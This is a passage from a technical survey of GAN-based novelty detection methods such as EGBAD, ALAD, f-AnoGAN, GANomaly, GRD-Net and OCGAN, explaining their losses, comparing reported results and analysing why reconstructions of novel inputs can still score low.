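The discriminator needs pairs of images and codes to detect when the encoder and generator disagree. Suppose the generator draws a 1 from every negative code and a 7 from every positive one, while the encoder gives 1s positive codes and 7s negative ones. The generated images look right and the codes have the right distribution, so a discriminator given only images or only codes could not detect the mismatch. A discriminator given both can identify the encoder's pairs, because the generator never pairs a 1 with a positive code. The encoder can make its pairs indistinguishable from the generator's only by using the same correspondence. At the theoretical optimum, the two kinds of pair have identical distributions, and the encoder inverts the generator.

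EGBAD's score has the same form as AnoGAN's, with a single pass through the encoder instead of the search:

$$A(x) = \alpha\,\lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\,L_D(x), \qquad \alpha = 0.9$$

Zenati and colleagues tried two versions of $L_D$. One is $-\log D(x, E(x))$, which is large when the discriminator gives the pair a low probability of being real. The other compares discriminator features for the original and the rebuilt image, as AnoGAN does.

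"Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection" tested EGBAD on MNIST by treating each digit in turn as novel and the other nine as familiar. EGBAD did better than AnoGAN overall, and the feature version of the score did better than the probability version. The second test used KDD99, a set of network-traffic records in which attacks outnumber normal traffic, so the attacks served as familiar data and the normal records as novel. On KDD99 the probability version did better, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.937, compared with 0.906 for the feature version. The best earlier method, an autoencoder combined with a mixture of Gaussians, also scored 0.937.

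The paper reports an F1 of 0.887 for AnoGAN on KDD99, with a precision of 0.879 and a recall of 0.830. These figures can't all be right, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and can't exceed their ordinary average, which is 0.854 here. EGBAD's lead over AnoGAN on this test is therefore probably larger than reported.

### ALAD: making the reconstruction match

The BiGAN's encoder and generator are guaranteed to invert each other only at the optimum, which real training may not reach. When it doesn't, $G(E(x))$ can be a plausible image that differs from $x$, and the BiGAN objective has no term that compares the two directly. A detector that scores reconstructions can then flag normal inputs as novel.

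*Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Romain and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with ALAD, the successor to EGBAD, which adds two discriminators to the one for image-code pairs. The first, $D_{xx}$, learns to distinguish $(x, x)$ from $(x, G(E(x)))$. It could do this by checking whether the two images are identical, so the only reliable way to fool it is to rebuild $x$ exactly. The second, $D_{zz}$, does the same for codes, distinguishing $(z, z)$ from $(z, E(G(z)))$. ALAD also uses spectral normalisation, which makes GAN training more stable by fixing the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input.

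The novelty score uses features from the layer of $D_{xx}$ just before its output:

$$A(x) = \lVert f_{xx}(x, x) - f_{xx}(x, G(E(x))) \rVert_1$$

Zenati and colleagues argue that pixel distance is unreliable because two images can look alike and still differ in many pixels. They also reject the output of $D_{xx}$ as a score because, if training succeeds, $D_{xx}$ can no longer distinguish a familiar image from its reconstruction.

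They tested these choices on SVHN and CIFAR-10, treating one class as familiar and the other nine as novel. The table gives the mean AUROC. The reduced version has only the pair discriminator and $D_{xx}$.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 0.541 | 0.595 |
| Reduced ALAD | 0.519 | 0.570 |
| Reduced ALAD with $D_{zz}$ | 0.529 | 0.536 |
| Reduced ALAD with spectral normalisation | 0.551 | 0.599 |
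| Full ALAD | 0.575 | 0.607 |
| Full ALAD, scored by Euclidean pixel distance | 0.583 | 0.601 |
| Full ALAD, scored by the output of $D_{xx}$ | 0.504 | 0.540 |

The score based on the discriminator's output is at chance on SVHN, which supports the warning about it. The case for using features instead of pixels is weak on images, because pixel distance did slightly better on SVHN and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Spectral normalisation helped more consistently than $D_{zz}$, which lowered the CIFAR-10 result when added alone. All the figures are low, and ALAD's lead of 0.012 over AnoGAN on CIFAR-10 is small compared with the reported spread of about 0.12.

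Results on tabular data were also mixed. On KDD99, the full ALAD had an F1 of 0.950, well above AnoGAN, but the reduced version did just as well. On a small set of heart-rhythm records, ALAD scored 0.515, below the 0.530 of isolation forest, a much simpler method that separates points by random splits.

When Zenati and colleagues examined the failures, they found novel images that ALAD had reconstructed too well. A detector trained on 3s from SVHN also gave fairly close reconstructions of 2s and 5s. Many of these reconstructions looked like 3s, so the network wasn't simply copying its input, but a 3 was close enough to the input to give a low error. A detector trained on cars had the same problem with trucks and ships. *Spot The Odd One Out* (2023) instead criticizes ALAD for checking the consistency of images and of codes in two separate spaces and ignoring the dependence between them. It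 proposes a discriminator for the complete cycle.

The gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. The two papers timed their encoders against their own implementations of AnoGAN, in milliseconds per batch:

| Test | AnoGAN | Encoder-based method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (EGBAD, feature score) | 7,260 | 9.4 | about 770 times |
| KDD99 (EGBAD, feature score) | 3,527 | 5.3 | about 660 times |
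| SVHN (ALAD) | 10,496 | 10.5 | about 1,000 times |
| CIFAR-10 (ALAD) | 10,774 | 10.5 | about 1,000 times |
| Heart rhythms (ALAD) | 1,102 | 41 | about 30 times |

Speed-ups of this size are plausible because AnoGAN runs 500 steps, each with a backward pass, while the other methods run an encoder and a generator once each.

### f-AnoGAN: adding the encoder afterwards

The AnoGAN group chose a simpler route in Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), *f-AnoGAN*. They first train a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator estimates a distance between the real and generated distributions instead of a probability. They then freeze both networks and train an encoder to find codes for the generator. *AutoQC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for microscope images that includes the method, gives the encoder's loss as

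$$\mathcal{L}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{n}\lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n_d}\lVert f(x) - f(G(E(x))) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $n_d$ is the number of discriminator features and $\kappa$ is a weight. The quantity inside the brackets also serves as the novelty score. Dividing by $n$ and $n_d$ makes the weight easier to interpret than AnoGAN's $\lambda$.

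The first term is the ordinary autoencoder loss, but with a frozen decoder. The decoder in an autoencoder can adapt to the encoder's codes, but here the encoder has to work with a generator that already produces familiar-looking images. *Anomaly Detection and Automatic Labeling for Solar Cell Quality Inspection* (2021) applies the same approach to solar cells, and the generator reconstructs a defective cell without its defect.

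Schlegl and colleagues compared three ways of training the encoder, summarised in a blog review by iamseungjun (2020). The first trains it to recover the known codes of generated images, so it never receives a real image in training, and even healthy scans are reconstructed inaccurately. The second uses real images and only the pixel term, which gives smoother but sometimes unrealistic reconstructions. The third, the version described above, adds the feature term. The encoder's output is also bounded, so every coordinate of a code stays within one standard deviation of the prior's mean. This keeps codes from drifting far outside the prior, which AnoGAN's loss did not prevent, and it improved accuracy with all three kinds of training. The 2018 Wasserstein GAN detector has a looser version of this constraint, a layer that normalises the codes to mean 0 and variance 1.

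f-AnoGAN was more accurate than AnoGAN at detecting fluid on the same retinal data, according to Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*. Three of the review's six authors had also worked on AnoGAN, but a separate comparison on retinal scans, *Anomaly Detection and Biomarkers Localization in Retinal Images* (2024), agrees on the order, with AUROC values of 0.849 and 0.815. Wittmann and colleagues caution that the original tests used small pieces of scans, while clinicians work with full-width ones. The method is still a common baseline, for example in *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (2026).

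### A fast code or the best code

An encoder has to use one fixed set of weights to find a good code for every image, whereas a search works on a single image until it runs out of steps. In the four-pixel example, the best code for the familiar image with left pixels of 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.7, which gives an error of 0.005. If the encoder returns 0.5 instead, the error is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.025, five times as large. The generator can produce a much closer image from the code 0.7, but the detector doesn't find that code.

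Researchers who edit photographs with GANs face the same choice between an encoder and a search, and call the task of finding a code "GAN inversion". *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) finds that encoders are generally less accurate than search, and *JoIN* (2023) states that they also generalise worse to new images. A common compromise, which *GAN Inversion* (2021) calls a hybrid, starts the search from the encoder's code. The search then needs fewer steps and is less likely to start from a code that it cannot improve into a good one.

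A closer reconstruction helps a detector only on familiar images. A better search may also find a better code for a novel image and so lower its novelty score. Wijayasiri, Bacarreza and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection* about a detector that turns program files into images to look for malware. They freeze the trained networks, adjust the encoder's codes in small steps and measure the change in detection rather than relying on reconstruction alone. The size of the improvement depended on the prior used in training.

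Another way to make an encoder and generator fit each other is to train them together on reconstruction from the start. GANomaly does this by making the generator itself an autoencoder.

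## Adding an image discriminator to the autoencoder

The simplest adversarially trained autoencoder replaces a GAN's generator with an autoencoder, and the discriminator learns to distinguish original training images from reconstructed ones. The encoder produces a code for each image, so there is no need to search for one, and training directly penalizes poor reconstruction.

### ALOCC

An early example is ALOCC. Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*, trained a convolutional autoencoder $R$, the reconstructor, against a discriminator $D$. They added Gaussian noise $\eta$ to each training image $x$, and $R$ had to return the clean image. The game has the usual GAN form:

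$$\min_R \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}[\log(1 - D(R(x+\eta)))]$$

If $\mathcal{L}_{R+D}$ stands for this objective, the full loss adds a pixel term with a weight $\lambda$, which Sabokrou and colleagues set to 0.4:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{R+D} + \lambda \lVert x - R(x+\eta) \rVert^2$$

Training stops when the pixel term falls below a small limit, and the results are sensitive to when it stops. To test an image $x$, ALOCC computes $D(R(x))$ and flags the image as novel if the value is low, even though $D$ learned during training to give reconstructions low values.

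The main claim is that $R$ refines in-class inputs and distorts novel ones, because it never learned to rebuild anything novel. Passing images through $R$ should then make them easier to separate. In most cases, according to Sabokrou and colleagues,

$$D(R(x_{\text{in}})) - D(R(x_{\text{novel}})) > D(x_{\text{in}}) - D(x_{\text{novel}})$$

They illustrate this with a detector trained on the digit 1, which badly distorted 6s and 7s. But 1 is probably the easiest digit for this test, because a network trained on it learns few of the strokes in other digits.

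The measured benefit of $R$ was small. One test used Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Images from one, three or five categories were treated as familiar, and an equal number of novel images came from a "clutter" category. The table gives the AUROC, with the strongest of seven earlier methods for comparison.

| Familiar categories | R-graph (earlier method) | $D(x)$ | $D(R(x))$ |
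|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.948 | 0.932 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.923 |

Using $R$ at test time added about 0.01. Sabokrou and colleagues mention that changes to the size and order of the convolutional layers could add 0.02 to 0.04, so the architecture mattered more than the refinement step. On MNIST, ALOCC had a higher F1 score than two earlier methods, whether 10% or 50% of the test images were novel. UCSD Ped2 is surveillance video of pedestrians in which cars and bicycles count as anomalies. On this dataset, $R$ lowered the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate) from 16% to 13%. The best rival, which also used motion, had 9%.

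### GANomaly

Also in 2018, Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, in *GANomaly*, added a second encoder. The first encoder $E$ turns an image into a code, the decoder $G$ rebuilds the image as $\hat{x} = G(E(x))$, and the second encoder $E'$ turns the rebuilt image into another code. $E'$ has the same layers as $E$ but its own weights. There is also a discriminator, and $f$ denotes the features from one of its intermediate layers. The autoencoder and $E'$ minimise three losses, averaged over the training images:

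$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}_x[f(\hat{x})] \rVert_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{con} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{enc} = \lVert E(x) - E'(\hat{x}) \rVert_2$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ makes the features of rebuilt images match those of real ones. Akcay and colleagues preferred this to the usual logarithmic loss because it makes GAN training more stable. The contextual loss $\mathcal{L}_{con}$ compares pixels, and the encoder loss $\mathcal{L}_{enc}$ compares the two codes. The three losses have weights of 1, 50 and 1, respectively.

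The novelty score is the distance between the codes:

$$A(x) = \lVert E(x) - E'(\hat{x}) \rVert_1$$

Suppose the image is an X-ray of a bag with a gun in it. If the decoder can't reproduce guns, the reconstructed image won't show one. The original image's code then contains some trace of the gun and the reconstruction's code doesn't, so the score is high.

Akcay and colleagues tested GANomaly on such X-rays, with these AUROC values:

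| Novel object | AnoGAN | EGBAD | GANomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, in image patches | 0.598 | 0.614 | 0.747 |
| Gun part, in image patches | 0.511 | 0.591 | 0.662 |
| Knife, in image patches | 0.599 | 0.587 | 0.520 |
| Complete firearm, concealed in baggage or a parcel | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.882 |

GANomaly was clearly better on firearms but close to chance on knives, which Akcay and colleagues attribute to the simple shape of a knife. It also had the highest AUROC for every class of MNIST and CIFAR-10 when that class was novel and the other nine were familiar. It took two to three milliseconds, compared with about nine for EGBAD.

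The task is much harder with nine familiar classes than with one. *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (Mesarcik, Ranguelova and colleagues, 2021) reports that GANomaly's mean AUROC falls from 0.965 with one familiar class to 0.753 with nine on MNIST, and from 0.695 to 0.532 on CIFAR-10.

### Exact copying satisfies the losses

Both designs rely on the autoencoder failing to rebuild novel inputs. If we leave out the noise for now, the adversarial loss does not ensure this failure. If ALOCC's $R$ returns every input unchanged, the pixel loss is zero. The rebuilt training images also have the same distribution as the originals, so the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the objective against the best discriminator then has its lowest possible value, −log 4. Copying therefore minimises both terms, whatever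 the value of $\lambda$.

An ideal detector, which rebuilds familiar images perfectly and distorts all others, has exactly the same training loss:

| | Copies every input | Rebuilds only familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel loss in training | 0 | 0 |
| Best discriminator's output on training images | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Adversarial loss | −log 4 | −log 4 |
| Reconstruction error on novel inputs | 0 | High |

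The two networks differ only in the last row, which doesn't affect any part of the loss, so both have the same loss. The adversarial term therefore can't prevent trivial reconstruction, but training won't necessarily end in copying either. The outcome depends on the architecture, the noise and the course of training.

An autoencoder that copies its input also satisfies GANomaly's losses. The contextual loss is zero, and the average features of real and rebuilt images match. The encoder loss becomes the distance between $E(x)$ and $E'(x)$, which is zero once the two encoders produce the same codes for familiar images. But GANomaly's score can still work, because the encoders have separate weights and may produce different codes for novel images.

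For example, the familiar four-pixel images from the first section always have a black right column. Suppose that one number in the first code is the average of the left pixels. The second encoder might instead compute the average of the left pixels minus the average of the right ones. The two rules give the same result for every familiar image, so training doesn't determine which one the second encoder learns. For a novel image with a black left column and right pixels of 0.8 and 0.6, the first encoder gives 0 and the second gives −0.7. This difference alone adds 0.7 to the score, even if the rebuilt image is a perfect copy. If the second encoder uses the same rule as the first, this number adds nothing for a perfect copy.

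Something like this may have happened on MNIST. Akcay and colleagues found that GANomaly rebuilt 2s well after training on the other nine digits, and concluded that the distance between codes could reveal anomalies that the images did not. Mesarcik and colleagues provide some support, using an autoencoder with a second encoder like GANomaly's. They compared each input with the reconstructions of its nearest neighbours among the training codes. With nine familiar digits, the AUROC was 0.822 when they compared images and 0.913 when they compared codes. On CIFAR-10, comparing codes raised it only from 0.513 to 0.551.

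### What the discriminator does add

A discriminator makes rebuilt images sharper. Suppose the code shows that a stroke passes through one of two neighbouring pixels but not which one, so the original is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1). The output (0.5, 0.5) has a mean squared error of 0.25, while the output (1, 0) has an error of 0 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. Training on squared error therefore produces a grey blur. A discriminator can easily detect the blur because no original has one, so the adversarial loss favours the sharp guess. The mean absolute error is 0.5 on average for both outputs, so it favours neither. This is consistent with the earlier finding that absolute error gives less blurry images than squared error, which Akcay and colleagues cite as their reason for using absolute error as the pixel loss.

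Sharper images don't necessarily improve detection. In this example, the sharp guess doubles the average squared error on familiar inputs. *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection* (2026) notes that in detectors that rebuild features, a deeper decoder rebuilds both normal and abnormal samples better, so a change to the decoder helps only if it widens the gap between their scores.

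The other benefit is the discriminator's features, which a detector can use in its novelty score, as AnoGAN and ALAD do.

### Noise and narrow codes

An autoencoder that copies its input exactly has a higher loss when the input is noisy. The noise in OCGAN, for example, has a variance of 0.2, so a network that returned the noisy image would have a mean squared error of 0.2 per pixel. Its output would also be visibly noisy, so a discriminator could reject it.

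However, the network can learn to remove noise from any image. Strokes look much the same in all digits, so a network that can clean up nine of them can probably clean up the tenth. It would then return a clean novel digit almost unchanged. The denoising autoencoder trained on 8s, for example, also rebuilt 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s.

In an MNIST test by Yamaç and colleagues, denoising was only marginally better than ordinary training. Their push-and-pull loss goes further. Let $\tilde{x}$ be an altered version of the training image $x$, let $\delta$ be the distance between them, and let $\hat{x}$ be the network's output for $\tilde{x}$. The loss is

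$$d(\hat{x}, x) + \max\bigl(0,\; \alpha\delta - d(\hat{x}, \tilde{x})\bigr)$$

where $d$ is a distance. The first term is ordinary denoising. The second penalises an output that stays too close to the altered input, and setting $\alpha$ to zero removes it.

Yamaç and colleagues also tested autoencoders trained on high-quality photographs. They measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. The ordinary autoencoder scored 63.0 on clean images and 62.7 on strongly blurred ones, so it copied both almost perfectly. With push-and-pull training, the scores were 43.4 and 30.5, so the squared error was about 20 times as large on blurred images as on clean ones. Over 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater scenes, the mean AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.929. The altered training images included blur and noise but no rain or underwater scenes.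 These networks had no discriminator, so the improvement came entirely from training on altered images.

On MNIST, the same change raised the AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. The code there had just nine numbers, which already prevented the autoencoder from copying most images. A narrow code still allows the mixtures and remote inputs described earlier, and it also discards detail. Perera and colleagues warn that this loss of detail worsens detection when the latent space is very small, even if every code in it decodes to a familiar image.

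### GRD-Net and its successor

*GRD-Net* (Ferrari, Fraccaroli and Lamma, 2022) combines GANomaly with DRÆM, an earlier detector that uses noise but no GAN discriminator. GRD-Net covers parts of each training image with Perlin noise, a random pattern of irregular patches, and the autoencoder must restore what is underneath. A separate segmentation network receives the original and the rebuilt image and learns to mark the noisy pixels. Users can mark a region of interest so the network ignores defects outside it.

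Ferrari and colleagues trained all three detectors for 200 passes through the data on four categories of MVTec-AD. The AUROC for whole images was:

| Category | GANomaly | DRÆM | GRD-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelnut | 0.785 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Metal nut | 0.700 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Pill | 0.743 | 0.979 | 0.985 |
| Cable | 0.757 | 0.918 | 0.995 |

DRÆM, which has no discriminator, came close to GRD-Net in three of the four categories. The noise and the segmentation network therefore probably account for most of the improvement over GANomaly. GRD-Net learned faster, reaching an AUROC of 0.967 on hazelnuts after ten passes, compared with 0.731 for DRÆM. But its autoencoder also had residual connections (shortcuts between layers that make deep networks easier to train), so the comparison doesn't separate their effect from the discriminator's.

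Ferrari and colleagues also compared two forms of code, each with 2,048 numbers. One kept a grid of 8 by 8 positions, and the other was dense, so each number could depend on the whole image. The grid code reproduced the random speckles on pills better, while the dense code was sometimes better at removing defects.

In March 2026, Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues published a version for a pharmaceutical production line in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*. They dropped the segmentation network and used a dense code of only 64 numbers for each patch of 256 by 256 pixels. They trained the system on 2.8 million patches from 782 strips of plastic vials, adding Perlin noise to about three quarters of the inputs. The novelty score is one minus the structural similarity (SSIM) between the input and its reconstruction. SSIM compares local brightness,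 contrast and structure.

The test set had 141 defective and 120 sound products. The machine inspected each one ten times and had to be right at least seven times. It met this standard for 96.8% of the defective products and 96.0% of the sound ones, and it was fast enough for the line, which allows 500 milliseconds between photographs. Ferrari and colleagues report no comparison with other methods and no version without the discriminator, so the results show that the system works but not how much the discriminator contributes.

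In one example, the network rebuilt a burn mark as a bubble, a common feature of defect-free vials. ALOCC relies on this kind of distortion. But Ferrari and colleagues also say that networks like GANomaly often reproduce the defect along with the rest of the image. They add noise to discourage this, and advise making the noise resemble the likely defects. The designer then has to guess what the defects will look like, and the detector may do worse on unexpected ones.

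### Balancing the losses

If the pixel loss has too little weight, the autoencoder can return a realistic image that doesn't match its input, and familiar inputs then get high novelty scores. If the pixel loss has too much weight, the discriminator hardly affects training.

The weights in different papers aren't directly comparable. ALOCC's 0.4 multiplies a sum over pixels, so for a 28 by 28 image it is equivalent to a weight of about 314 on the mean squared error. GANomaly's 50 multiplies an absolute error, and its adversarial loss is a distance between features rather than a logarithm. Comparing the weighted losses during training is more useful. After 500 passes through a set of vial images, GRD-Net's adversarial loss was 0.00014 and its contextual loss was 0.0146. After weighting by 1 and 50, the contextual loss was more than 5,000 times as large. This suggests that training was mostly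 ordinary reconstruction, although the size of a loss isn't the size of its gradient.

The 2026 system keeps the weights of 1, 50 and 1. Its contextual loss combines a pixel term with an SSIM term. The SSIM term contributed most to reconstruction quality but could be unstable on images with a lot of random detail. Ferrari and colleagues therefore doubled the weight of the pixel term, which slowed training.

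Choosing weights by detection accuracy requires novel examples. Akcay and colleagues show how AUROC on MNIST varied with the weights and the code size when 2 was the novel digit, and they used the settings that gave the highest AUROC. Without novel examples, one can compare the error on held-out familiar images with the error on images altered by hand, but this tests only the chosen alterations.

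### Reconstructions or random codes

In ALOCC, GANomaly and GRD-Net, the discriminator evaluates reconstructions of training images. It can instead evaluate images decoded from random codes, as in an ordinary GAN and in OCGAN.

The ordinary GAN objective doesn't include the encoder, so reconstructing the training images perfectly is no longer enough to optimize this objective. An autoencoder that copies every image must also have codes for novel images. If those codes are drawn at random, the decoder produces novel images, and the discriminator can learn to reject them.

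Suppose that in every familiar four-pixel image, both left pixels have the same brightness $b$, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the right pixels are black. The encoder outputs $z = b$, and the decoder sets the left pixels to $z$. All familiar reconstructions are perfect, so a discriminator that evaluates only reconstructions can't tell them from the originals. But the autoencoder also copies an entirely black image, which is unfamiliar. If random codes are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, half the decoded images have a darker left column than any training image, and the discriminator can reject them. The decoder can fix this by setting the left pixels to $0.5 + z/2$, which gives a familiar image for every code in that range.

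To keep rebuilding familiar images, the encoder must then output $z = 2b - 1$. The black image gets the code −1, which the decoder turns back into black. The autoencoder still copies this novel image because random draws never include −1. If the encoder can only output numbers between 0 and 1, the nearest code is 0 and the error is 0.125, as it was for the generator in the previous section.

Besides limiting the range of the codes, training has to spread the codes of familiar images over the whole range, which is the purpose of a latent discriminator. Otherwise, the encoder could pack the codes of all images, familiar and novel, into a tiny part of the range that random draws almost never reach. The decoder could then copy any image from its code in that part and produce familiar images everywhere else.

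## Adding a latent discriminator

Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) introduced the latent discriminator in *Adversarial Autoencoders* to turn an autoencoder into a generator of new images. The discriminator makes the encoder match its codes to a prior, and was later used in novelty detection.

### Matching codes to a prior

The decoder of an ordinary autoencoder makes a poor generator because its user doesn't know which codes lead to sensible images. This is easier if the codes of the training images follow a known distribution. Let $q(z|x)$ be the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for an image $x$, which is a single point if the encoder has no randomness. Pooling the codes of all the training data gives

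$$q(z) = \int q(z|x)\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\, dx$$

An adversarial autoencoder makes $q(z)$, the distribution of codes across all images, match the prior $p(z)$. An individual image can have any code as long as the codes together follow $p(z)$.

Training has two phases for each batch of images. In the reconstruction phase, the encoder and decoder reduce the reconstruction error as usual. In the regularisation phase, the discriminator first learns to distinguish codes from samples of the prior, and then the encoder changes its codes to fool the discriminator. The encoder acts as a GAN's generator, taking images as input and producing codes. There is no image discriminator. Makhzani and colleagues point out that this task is easier than a standard GAN's, because the distribution to match is simple and has perhaps 20 dimensions instead of 1,000.

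The earlier variational autoencoder also matches codes to a prior, but its penalty requires a formula for the prior, while a latent discriminator only needs samples from it. Makhzani and colleagues matched codes to a Gaussian, a mixture of ten Gaussians and a spiral. With a two-number code and a Gaussian prior, the codes of held-out MNIST digits filled the latent space without visible holes, while a variational autoencoder with the same architecture left several small regions empty. Such holes are easy to see in a plot of two-number codes, but codes of 20 numbers can't be plotted in a comparable way.

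Filling the holes should help novelty detection by leaving fewer places where the decoder can produce something unfamiliar. *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders* (2017) added noisy inputs to the same design. Neither method checks the images that the decoder produces from random codes, but OCGAN does.

### The losses in OCGAN

Perera and colleagues combine a denoising autoencoder with a latent discriminator $D_z$, an image discriminator $D_x$ and a classifier $C$. The encoder ends with a tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1, so a code of $d$ numbers always lies in the cube $(-1,1)^d$.

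Let $\eta$ be Gaussian noise with variance 0.2, and let $s$ be a code drawn uniformly from the cube. The reconstruction loss compares the output with the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\,\lVert x - G(E(x+\eta)) \rVert^2$$

The latent discriminator and the encoder play the usual GAN game, but with codes instead of images:

$$\min_E \max_{D_z}\; \mathbb{E}_s[\log D_z(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}[\log(1 - D_z(E(x+\eta)))]$$

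The image discriminator and the decoder play the ordinary version:

$$\min_G \max_{D_x}\; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D_x(x)] + \mathbb{E}_s[\log(1 - D_x(G(s)))]$$

Because this discriminator evaluates images decoded from random codes, copying the training images isn't enough to satisfy it.

The classifier learns to give high outputs to reconstructions of familiar images and low outputs to images decoded from random codes:

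$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}[\log C(G(E(x+\eta)))] - \mathbb{E}_s[\log(1 - C(G(s)))]$$

Both groups of images come from the decoder, so the classifier can't separate them just by detecting the decoder's blur. It is used to find codes that decode badly. The autoencoder isn't trained to fool the classifier, so the classifier doesn't need to be evenly matched with the decoder, and Perera and colleagues could make it much larger than the image discriminator, with 64 channels in its first layer compared with 12.

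If $s'$ denotes the codes found with the classifier's help, the loss for the encoder and decoder is

$$\mathcal{L}_{AE} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{rec} - \mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}[\log D_z(E(x+\eta))] - \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\log D_x(G(s'))]$$

The last two terms use the form that Goodfellow and colleagues recommend for stronger gradients early in training. The latent term affects only the encoder, the image term only the decoder, and the reconstruction term both. Perera and colleagues chose the weight of 10 by looking at the quality of the reconstructions. The appropriate weight depends on whether the squared error is summed over pixels, as in the formula, or averaged, since for a 28 by 28 image the sum is 784 times the average.

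### One round of training

For each batch, the published algorithm updates the networks in this order:

1. Encode the noisy training images and draw random codes from the cube. Update the classifier using the images decoded from both, with all other networks frozen.
2. Update both discriminators. The latent one compares random codes with encoded images, and the image one compares training images with images decoded from random codes.
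3. Freeze every network and move the random codes by five gradient steps towards images that the classifier rejects.
4. Update the encoder and decoder with $\mathcal{L}_{AE}$, using the moved codes in the image term.

The discriminators train on the original random codes, because Perera and colleagues expected the worse images from step 3 to hinder the discriminators' training. Step 3 begins only once random codes produce reasonable images. At test time, the novelty score is the reconstruction error, so the discriminators and the classifier are not needed.

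### Which way to move the codes

The search in step 3 must lower the classifier's output. With 1 as the label for in-class images and 0 for rejected ones, each step of size $\alpha$ is

$$s \leftarrow s - \alpha \nabla_s\bigl[-\log(1 - C(G(s)))\bigr]$$

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.8 for the image decoded from $s$, so the loss in brackets is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If the step lowers the classifier's output to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.36. The decoder then has to improve an image that the classifier classifies as unfamiliar.

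The published algorithm uses a label of 1 in this step, which is easy to misread. The same instruction to back-propagate reduces the loss elsewhere in the algorithm, but reducing it here would move codes towards images that the classifier accepts, the opposite of what the paper's text describes. The training script that Perera and colleagues released, *andgan.py*, uses a label of 0 and reduces the loss, as in the formula above. Yi's independent *Tensorflow Implementation of OCGAN* does the same.

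Increasing the loss for label 1 would also move codes in the right direction, but with different step sizes. If the classifier's output is 0.9, the gradient for label 0 is nine times as large as the gradient for label 1. The label-0 version is therefore better at moving codes whose images the classifier still accepts.

In the examples Perera and colleagues show, the search turned some images into different digits, such as a 2 into a 7. Other images hardly changed, which they consider harmless because training then continues with ordinary random codes. They also show random images from a network trained on 9s. One looked like a 0 without the search, but all of them looked like 9s with it.

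The classifier becomes less useful as the decoder improves. If random codes and encoded images produced the same distribution of images, the best classifier would output one half everywhere, so its gradient would be zero and could not guide the search. The classifier also gets few training examples from a rare bad region, so it may not learn to reject images from that region.

### Why a novel input should have a high error

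Perera and colleagues argue that if every code represents the familiar class, the network can't represent anything else well. To state this exactly, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of in-class images and suppose that two conditions hold:

- The encoder maps every input, familiar or novel, into the cube.
- The decoder turns every point of the cube into an in-class image.

The reconstruction $G(E(x))$ is then an in-class image for any input $x$. It can't be closer to $x$ than the closest in-class image is, so

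$$\lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert \;\ge\; \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - m \rVert$$

In the four-pixel example from the previous section, the left pixels of familiar images share a brightness between 0.5 and 1. The mean squared error for an entirely black image is therefore at least 0.125, whether the code comes from an encoder or a search within the cube. A worse code raises the error, for example to 0.28 if both left pixels become 0.75.

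The bound is not useful for in-class inputs, since their distance to the nearest in-class image is zero. A decoder that produced the same 8 from every code would meet both conditions but reconstruct most other 8s badly. The detector therefore also needs low errors on in-class images, and the reconstruction loss provides these. The table shows what each part of OCGAN contributes.

| Part | What it is meant to ensure | How reliably |
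|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Every input has a code in the cube | Always |
| Image discriminator | Points of the cube decode to in-class images | On average over random codes |
| Search with the classifier | Codes that random draws miss also decode to in-class images | Only where the classifier recognises a bad image |
| Latent discriminator | Familiar codes spread throughout the cube | On average over familiar images |
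| Reconstruction loss | Familiar images have low errors | Approximately, for images like those in training |

The latent discriminator contributes only indirectly to the two conditions. It keeps the encoder from packing all its codes into a tiny part of the cube, the loophole described at the end of the previous section. It also lets the reconstruction loss train the decoder on codes from all over the cube. Without it, the decoder would have to learn to produce in-class images in large regions where it never receives a familiar code.

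In practice, decoded images are only approximately in-class. Salehi and colleagues describe OCGAN's outputs as resembling the normal class "entirely or at least roughly". If every decoded image is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some in-class image, the triangle inequality gives a weaker bound:

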